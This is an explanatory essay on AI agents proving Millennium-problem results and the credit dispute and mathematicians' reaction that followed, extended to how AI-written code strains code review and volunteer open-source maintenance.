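OpenAI gave versions A to D to separate groups of AI agents that could send one another messages. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, blowup for the Euler equations without a force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

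Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. At a news conference that Live Science covered, company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. That is fifteen times the prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim.

OpenAI contacted Buckmaster on Sunday. He published his and Alpöge's results shortly before midnight on Monday, with a statement about what had happened. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later.

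### Two accounts of what happened

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method, Scientific American reported. He was suspicious because hardly anyone else he knew of was trying to prove blowup with a smooth force. The two had also put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether the company had trained the new model on those sessions and got no answer. By his account, OpenAI proposed that he write up its result alone, without Alpöge, and when he said he would go public, someone asked why he would ruin his career. But he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

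OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that no one looked up specific user data to solve the problem. It says it offered them a joint announcement recognizing their priority because it believed from the rumor that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out.

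The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and any group assigned version C or D would have been looking for blowup with a force. Bubeck also said the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. But outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they have to rely on the company's account for the rest.

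Both sides agree that a rumor about the pair's work helped set off the effort. OpenAI's account also supports one of Buckmaster's complaints. He says he was first told the model had simply been given the problem, when in fact a team had been steering it.

### What each side proved, and what has followed

OpenAI released two papers, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* and *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. In the first, the fluid starts at rest, and its speed becomes unbounded while its energy stays bounded. The result holds for every positive viscosity and establishes versions C and D. In the second, the blowup needs no outside force and starts from smooth motion confined to a limited region.

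| Announced | By | Equations | Outside force | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Three simpler models: porous medium, two-dimensional Boussinesq, three-dimensional Euler | Smooth | Checked in Lean, badly written |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Three-dimensional Euler | None | Written proof |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Three-dimensional Navier–Stokes | Smooth | Checked in Lean, with a long written proof |
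| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Three-dimensional Euler | None | Checked in Lean and readable |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Three-dimensional Navier–Stokes | None | Checked in Lean, still needs a professional write-up |

The last result is the strongest, because it shows that a viscous fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the proof's strategy as one experts had expected to work. The proof uses a computer to find an approximate solution, then shows that an exact one lies close to it. Tao considers the unforced Euler proof the best digested of that day's three announcements and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the least, though he notes that the Riemann proof at least has a human author mathematicians can talk to.

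Two weeks after the announcement of OpenAI's proof, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award a prize. Its rules, as TVP World summarizes them, require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute defends this "unhurried" process and ties acceptance of a proof to understanding.

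### The Fields medalists' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published three days after OpenAI's announcement. They argue that AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians solve them to reach understanding. A famous problem used to serve as a landmark because anyone who solved it almost certainly had new ideas that others could study. The medalists fear that companies "could destroy fertile ground" for such ideas by producing true-or-false answers faster and faster. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to cite earlier work properly.

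The medalists accept that AI could speed up real mathematical study. They ask mathematicians, companies and society to deal with these problems urgently but don't propose any specific measures, so a company could agree with everything they say without changing what it does. AGMAI made more detailed requests later that month.

The real test of OpenAI's response was its October release, in which the company again drew many results from an unreleased model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the number of results as 706, but other counts are as low as 372. Alpöge's unreadable Riemann proof also came from an internal model, at Anthropic. He says it runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The misalignment that the medalists describe therefore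 applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures after eight days, according to Loh, compared with about 4,000 for the Leiden Declaration, which had been open since June. But not everyone was angry. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrates the result but calls the private model "a major problem". Avigad found the tone on mathematicians' blogs generally positive. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) thinks mathematicians should take communal pride in an AI's good ideas, since language models draw on what people have already worked out.

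The sharpest criticism, quoted by Loh, came from the economist Joshua Gans, who called the reaction "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Gans has a point, since Fields medalists have done well under the old rules. But his criticism doesn't answer their claim that the public also loses something if people stop developing the understanding that later science depends on.

### Are good problems running out?

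On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao posted two warnings on Mathstodon. The first was that people are using up good open problems without replenishing them. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any of them teach us anything. Tao (2026) compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

That answers the objection that the supply of problems is infinite. A better objection is that solved problems lead to new ones. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) says the October release barely touched the central questions of the Langlands program, a vast project linking number theory to other fields. He adds that even solving all of them would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

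Calegari is probably right about mathematics as a whole, but a particular field could still run short of problems for years. Suppose a field has 100 good open problems. Each year people solve 10, and each solution leads to one new problem once somebody understands it, so the total stays at 100. AI then starts solving 50 a year, but people still understand only 10 of the solutions. The field loses 50 problems a year and gains 10, so it runs out in two and a half years. If each understood solution led to five new problems, the supply would hold steady. Unless AI also becomes good at posing questions, the supply of new problems depends on how many solutions people understand rather than how many exist.

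So far AI has left most open problems unsolved, including nearly all of those in the August test of Erdős problems. A shortage of open problems would hurt doctoral students first, because they need a problem that is likely to stay open for several years.

Choosing a problem is hard when nobody knows what AI will solve next. Tao (2026) complains that no clear line separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because companies won't disclose their failures. His own experience illustrates this. According to Williams, Tao speculated not long before November that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A company could help with little effort by publishing a list of the problems its model failed to solve. The list would go out of date with each new model, but it would still save some students from choosing a bad problem.

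### Rumors and secrecy

Tao's second warning was that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians then have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. The Navier–Stokes case closely fits this warning, and the rumor didn't have to be accurate to trigger the effort.

Publishing a result carries a similar risk. Julia Stadlmann worked for two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to the record for bounded gaps between primes, which Polymath 8 had worked to lower. Koukoulopoulos (2026) reports in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* that AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He accepts that people should publish stronger results, but worries about a system in which well-funded organizations can overshadow years of a young researcher's work almost at once. Buckmaster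 (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, likewise says that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect the ideas of students and postdocs and to recognize their contributions.

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. Such secrecy can keep a rumor from setting off a race, but it doesn't protect mathematicians from a company that tries every famous problem anyway. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge announced a proof, and nothing suggests that this started a race. Masullo still had to release the 900-page draft unfinished because Alpöge had announced first, and mathematicians are still checking it.

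Researchers who want secrecy may also have to give up the best tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the main question of trust as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster and Alpöge couldn't have worked as fast without those tools. If mathematicians come to believe, even wrongly, that companies learn from their drafts, they will have to choose between working fast and keeping their work private.

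### The companies' best case

Companies have some good arguments for what they did. Two people used tools sold by OpenAI and Anthropic to make progress in weeks on a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Amateurs and mathematicians at poorer universities can buy the same subscriptions. OpenAI also published its Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean version for anyone to read.

Holding a proof back would have had drawbacks too, since other mathematicians might have worked for years on a question that somebody had already answered. OpenAI also said that the world needs to know how fast AI is improving, and a solved Millennium problem shows that better than a benchmark score. It added that building AI that people can steer may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

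These are good reasons to publish, but they don't explain the hurry. Blowup has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine points out, so nobody would have suffered if OpenAI had given the pair a few more weeks to finish their papers. Competition explains the hurry better. The public value of such a result is mostly the understanding people gain from it, and rushing makes that understanding harder to get.

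Three days before its announcement, Tao (2026) suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than a solution. This would give them better incentives, but companies like contests that a computer can judge in hours. Judging an insight takes people and time, so mathematicians have a reason to run the contest and companies have a reason to avoid it.

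### What mathematicians can withhold

Mathematicians could keep their best problems to themselves. This works for a test, as First Proof showed with its unpublished problems, but thousands of open problems are already in print. Hiding new ones would also create the secrecy Tao fears.

Mathematicians have more leverage through data, at least for unpublished work. A single professor has to accept a company's standard terms, but a group of universities could refuse to buy its products unless the company promises not to train on their researchers' drafts and lets an outside auditor check. OpenAI's admission about de-identified data gives universities something specific to ask for. Such an agreement would not slow the models companies have now, because they already have the published literature.

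Refereeing used to be mathematicians' strongest source of leverage over AI companies, because a company needed experts to confirm a proof. Lean now does most of that checking, and newspapers report a result long before a journal could. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, can insist on two years of scrutiny before awarding its prize, but OpenAI got worldwide attention in a day and doesn't want the money.

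Companies still need mathematicians to explain which results matter. The medalists point out that AI's ideas would "never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop them. But a boycott would fail as soon as a few people started reading, and mathematicians would be curious about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could more realistically read the proofs and, as the Harvard report recommends, give more credit to whoever explains them.

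Calegari concludes that mathematicians should work on hiring, publishing and training, which they control far better than they control trillion-dollar companies. This advice is sensible, but it does not address the race itself. A joint standard among companies might slow it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. AI companies could similarly agree to wait 90 days before publishing a proof they find after learning that somebody else is close to one. To prevent false claims of being close, people would first have to deposit a dated draft with a neutral body.

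All the leading AI companies would need to sign a rule to wait before publishing, because any company that waited alone would risk a rival publishing first. Mathematicians can draft such a rule and criticize anyone who breaks it, but only governments could make it binding.

### A CERN for AI

Koukoulopoulos instead wants governments to fund and build frontier AI for academic research, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose accelerators no single country could easily afford. Every researcher would get free basic access, and projects that needed many agents or a lot of computing would apply for those resources. He gives four reasons: some scientific data is confidential, unpublished ideas need protection, companies' incentives differ from those of science, and companies give people they choose access to models that nobody else can buy. Klowden and Tao also favor publicly funded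 models.

He thinks Canada and the European Union could start from money they have already promised for computing:

| Source | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | AI computing, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion | Up to seven large AI computing centers, also meant to attract at least €20 billion more |

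Canada's share comes to C$400 million a year. At OpenAI's quoted $15 million (roughly C$20 million) each, that would pay for about 20 efforts a year on the scale of Navier–Stokes, with nothing left for ordinary users or other sciences. Basic access is much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's ten First Proof solutions cost $36 in total.

A public laboratory would also need a model to run. A particle accelerator stays useful for decades, but a leading AI model can fall behind within months. Governments could keep paying to train new models, license them from the same companies, or run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models would probably be the cheapest way to begin, and Guillen sees them as the start of a world in which different communities develop AI for their own purposes.

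Governance would be at least as hard as funding. At CERN, each member state has a vote on the governing council, and committees of scientists decide which experiments to run. A mathematical version would need a committee to decide whether a team may run thousands of AI agents on a problem that a doctoral student is working on. That committee would be closer to a planner with authority than anything mathematics has had, but it would control only the laboratory's own computers.

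Koukoulopoulos admits that public AI can't stop private companies from pursuing results. Public AI could also add to the backlog, because more researchers would use powerful systems to produce proofs. Its clearest benefit would be confidentiality. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have kept their drafts on machines that no competitor owned, and nobody would have wondered what OpenAI's model had learned from them.

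## Whether the comparison holds for software

AI made code easy to produce before it did the same for mathematics, and researchers have measured its effects on programming more closely. There is now enough evidence to test the suggestion in The Decoder that Tao's comparison also applies to coding.

### From proofs to pull requests

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else reads before accepting it. That reader is a colleague in a company, or a maintainer, often a volunteer, in an open-source project, whose code anyone can copy and modify. AI can write the change in minutes, but the maintainer reads no faster than before. When Tao's comparison is applied to software, AI-written code is therefore the car, and code review and volunteer maintenance are the old street.

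Like proving a theorem, reviewing code has side benefits. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) says review is meant to prevent defects, make code more readable and spread knowledge of it. By writing and reading the code, maintainers learn why an odd-looking line is there and what would break without it. They seldom write this down. If AI writes and reads the code instead, a project could end up with a working program that nobody knows how to change.

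### How much code AI writes

Nobody has measured AI's share of all new code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's share reached 75 percent in April, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and that engineers approve the code. It also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47 percent figure from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The surveys are less reliable than a company's records, but they suggest that AI writes or helps write a large share of new code even outside the biggest technology companies.

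### Whether it makes programmers faster

The best-known controlled trial found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers had expected it to save time.

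METR began a larger trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent and the new ones' by 4 percent, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks for that reason. One said that working the old way felt like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

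This is close to Tao's comparison, and it also explains why the experiment failed, since a trial comparing cars with walking needs people who are still willing to walk.

Later evidence is less rigorous but suggests larger gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex tool would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

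### More code, but not much more software

Faster programmers don't necessarily deliver more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that hadn't adopted it yet. Quartz (2026) reported on a separate study of more than 100,000 developers. Faros AI, a vendor that tracks engineering teams, gives its own figures in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

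| Source | Extra code | Extra finished software |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, on AI agents | 30% more lines, 23% more pull requests | No significant increase, and 12% at most |
| Quartz, on the latest tools | 741% more lines | 20% more releases |
| Faros AI | 98% more pull requests merged | Delivery measures flat |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because AI can write more lines than a task needs. But all three sources show the same gap, and Chen and Stratton found a likely cause in code review, the kind of bottleneck one would expect from Tao's comparison. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision.

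The effect on quality is less clear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's finding that bugs rose by 9 percent and review time by 91 percent on teams that used AI heavily. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a large industry survey, found that AI adoption increased the speed and instability of software delivery. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes that later caused bugs became less common over time, perhaps because models improved and reviewers learned what to look for.

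Some developers seem to be gaining less from AI than they did. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in a year. This is surprising because the tools were improving. Developers may no longer count the time they spend correcting AI as time saved, or they may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

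### Who reads the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of AI crowding software work the way cars crowd streets. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

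The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
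| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the total number of pull requests tripled. Reviewers dealt with the extra work mostly by approving changes without commenting, and AI reviewed many of the rest. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so roughly nine times as many got no human review.

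There were no obvious failures. Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than changes did. He and colleagues point out, however, that such measures can miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company's target also counted merged changes, so it didn't measure how well anyone understood them.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that public projects on GitHub merged pull requests from AI agents faster than those from people in every month it studied. A smaller share of the agents' pull requests got any review, so part of that speed may come from nobody reading them, though the share reviewed was rising over time.

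When people look closely at AI code, they find problems familiar from AI proofs. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 47 percent of reviewers said that changes were too large at least half the time, and 27 percent said that code was subtly incorrect that often. One reviewer described an AI fix that solved its problem but broke how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the damage only after accepting the fix.

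### Volunteers have less room

A company can hire reviewers or pay for AI ones, but an open-source project has to rely on whoever volunteers. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 popular projects with more than 1.2 million pull requests. They projected the pattern of 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared it with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8 percent above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers accepted fell by about 1 percent overall, but by 18 percent for people who contributed just once.

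The increase is smaller than the word "flood" suggests. The study also has no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed. The drop for one-time contributors is more worrying because projects find future maintainers among them. Some of these contributors wrote their own code and may have had a harder time getting it accepted because maintainers had become suspicious of strangers.

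Mentors also lost a way of teaching. One mentor cited by Afroz and colleagues said that a newcomer's code used to reveal what had confused its author, and that AI now hides that confusion. Tao similarly worries that polished AI proofs hide where the difficulty was. Another mentor said that reviewing felt like "free work for robots".

### How projects responded

Software projects have tried all four of the responses open to mathematicians, often at the same time.

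GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who adopted the reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14 percent more review comments.

The increase in pull requests looks like the induced demand that fills new roads. But the extra pull requests from people mostly came in the first month, and people later submitted fewer than in the comparison group. Only pull requests from automated accounts kept increasing, and most of these accounts were simple programs that make routine updates, not AI agents. Maintainers may also have turned the reviewer on because they expected a busy period. The study shows that AI review didn't reduce maintainers' workload, which is a weaker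 result than Duranton and Turner's for roads.

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers who studied 100,000 developers are more hopeful and expect AI to relieve the later bottlenecks as it improves.

Programmers have built roads for machines for decades, in the form of tests that run automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 73 percent said they were likely to tighten such checks, the most popular of 11 options, compared with 48 percent for AI reviewers. Developers also write instruction files that tell agents how to build and test a project. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* favors detailed specifications that limit what AI may generate, so that less bad code reaches reviewers.

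He and colleagues found some support for building software with machines in mind. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern languages, so their age may not explain the larger increase.

**Keeping AI out.** Some projects reject AI contributions because they doubt the code's quality or origin, or want a person to answer for it, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Others refuse all unsolicited pull requests, which also keeps out human strangers. Jazzband, a collective with 84 projects, had let everyone who joined change its code directly. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close. He said, as quoted by Willison (2026), that AI-generated spam had made open membership "untenable", and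 that GitHub had responded by letting projects switch off pull requests.

**Common rules.** Most written policies allow AI under conditions. Among those that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes, 78 percent permit it, 74 percent require human involvement and 51 percent require disclosure. Afroz and colleagues give three examples of stricter rules:

- Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit. It penalizes low-effort AI work.
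- The Linux kernel requires a human to sign off on AI-assisted code and a tag to identify the assistance. It also keeps duplicate AI-generated security reports off its private list.
- The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of security bugs in January 2026. About one report in six had once been valid, but this had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

Ending curl's payments for bug reports is the most interesting of these because it changed the incentive to submit them. Maintainers had to read 20 or 30 reports to find one real bug, up from six, while each submitter still had a chance of being paid. Similarly, a city that paid people to drive downtown should end the payments before widening the road.

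Survey respondents also liked a version of Tao's test. Two thirds were likely to make contributors show that they understood their code, but only 39 percent were likely to rely on verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The second rule mostly helps people whom project members already know, so a capable stranger has a better chance of contributing under the first.

### The end of decomp.dev's public index

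The closest match to Tao's fears is a website for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. Studios release games as machine code, which people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, volunteers write new source code that produces exactly the same machine code. People can then fix the game, study it or move it to another device. A medium-sized game used to take several people years.

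The site, decomp.dev, started in 2024 and showed each project's progress. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was shutting down because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far easier, and Encounter accepted that AI could speed it up considerably with good guidance and code review.

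The complaint was about how people used AI. Some took a group's unfinished work, had AI complete it, and released it separately without contributing anything back. Others rushed out barely working versions of games while volunteers were still rebuilding the code. Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people led. The progress figures used to be motivating because each fraction of a percent took effort, but they had become "a hollow numbers game".

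Polymath 8 also relied on a number that people enjoyed lowering, and the number motivated mathematicians because it was hard to lower. The figures on decomp.dev lost their appeal once anyone could raise them by paying for more AI. Builders of machine-friendly mathematics projects who also want people to take part should expect their own measures of progress to lose appeal in the same way.

Decompilation projects did have side benefits. The hobbyist jackpriceburns writes in *Show HN* that he or she started decompiling a favorite childhood game with almost no experience of the languages involved, and later built a site to teach others. Someone who asks an AI for the finished code misses that education. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some other decompilation communities have also given up.

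This is largely the loss of community that Tao warns of, but the loss is not complete. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* specifies that the closure applies to the public index, and Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) says decomp.dev will keep its records of existing projects. Players and archivists may also get more games sooner. Much of the harm came from people taking others' work, which a norm about credit could have reduced even with the same AI.

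Decompilation is also unusually similar to formal mathematics. A computer can confirm an exact match with the original program as decisively as Lean confirms a proof, and many volunteers care about the work at least as much as the result. The comparison fits payroll software less well, because few of the programmers who maintain it would mind if AI finished the work first.

### Where software differs from mathematics

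Most software has no check as decisive as a Lean proof. A test checks a program's answers only for particular inputs. Suppose an AI writes a calendar that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It would pass tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but get 2100 wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A Lean proof could cover every year, but only if someone had stated the leap-year rule correctly.

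Programmers accept the weaker check because they can usually repair a program after release. Users mainly want the program to work and have no reason to ask whether its author could give a talk about it, so much of Tao's case for digestion doesn't apply to software. A company may be content with code that nobody has read, but a mathematician who gets a correct but incomprehensible proof doesn't get much of what the proof was meant to provide.

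But unlike a proof, which stays true, a program often stops working if everyone leaves it alone. Laws change, phones get new operating systems, and attackers discover weaknesses. Somebody then has to change the code, which is harder if nobody understands it. Software developers may therefore have to deal with the technical debt that Cohn describes by a particular date.

AI could make those later changes too. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code others had written with AI than code written without it. They also cite a study linking AI assistants to weaker understanding and ownership of code. Both findings can be true, since a person might manage one change to an unfamiliar program and still be unable to run it for ten years.

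Firms can also reorganize work in ways that mathematicians can't. The company with the doubling target sent most changes to AI reviewers within months of setting it, and later approved some automatically. No mathematical society could impose that on every journal. But output barely increased when the officer announced the target. It rose as individual developers started using AI and gained experience with it.

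### Which parts carry over

Tao's claim that faster cars are not enough holds up well in software. Companies have had both good AI programmers and AI reviewers, and human attention still limited how much they delivered. His stronger claim, that improving only the cars can reduce the capacity of the whole network, has much less support. The large studies all found that the amount of finished software increased a little or stayed flat.

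The case for giving AI separate roads is stronger in software than in mathematics, because automatic tests already check far more code changes than people could. The case for protecting walkers, the people who work without AI, depends on whether they are employees or volunteers. A firm would keep some code for people mostly to train engineers and preserve the knowledge needed in an emergency. In a volunteer project, people may leave if the work stops being rewarding, and nobody can require them to return.

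Mathematics is organized more like the volunteer projects than like Google. Universities pay mathematicians, but hardly anyone pays them to referee, and no manager can tell them which proofs to read. The experience of curl and decomp.dev is therefore a better guide to what mathematicians may face than Google's, even though Google has far more AI-written code.
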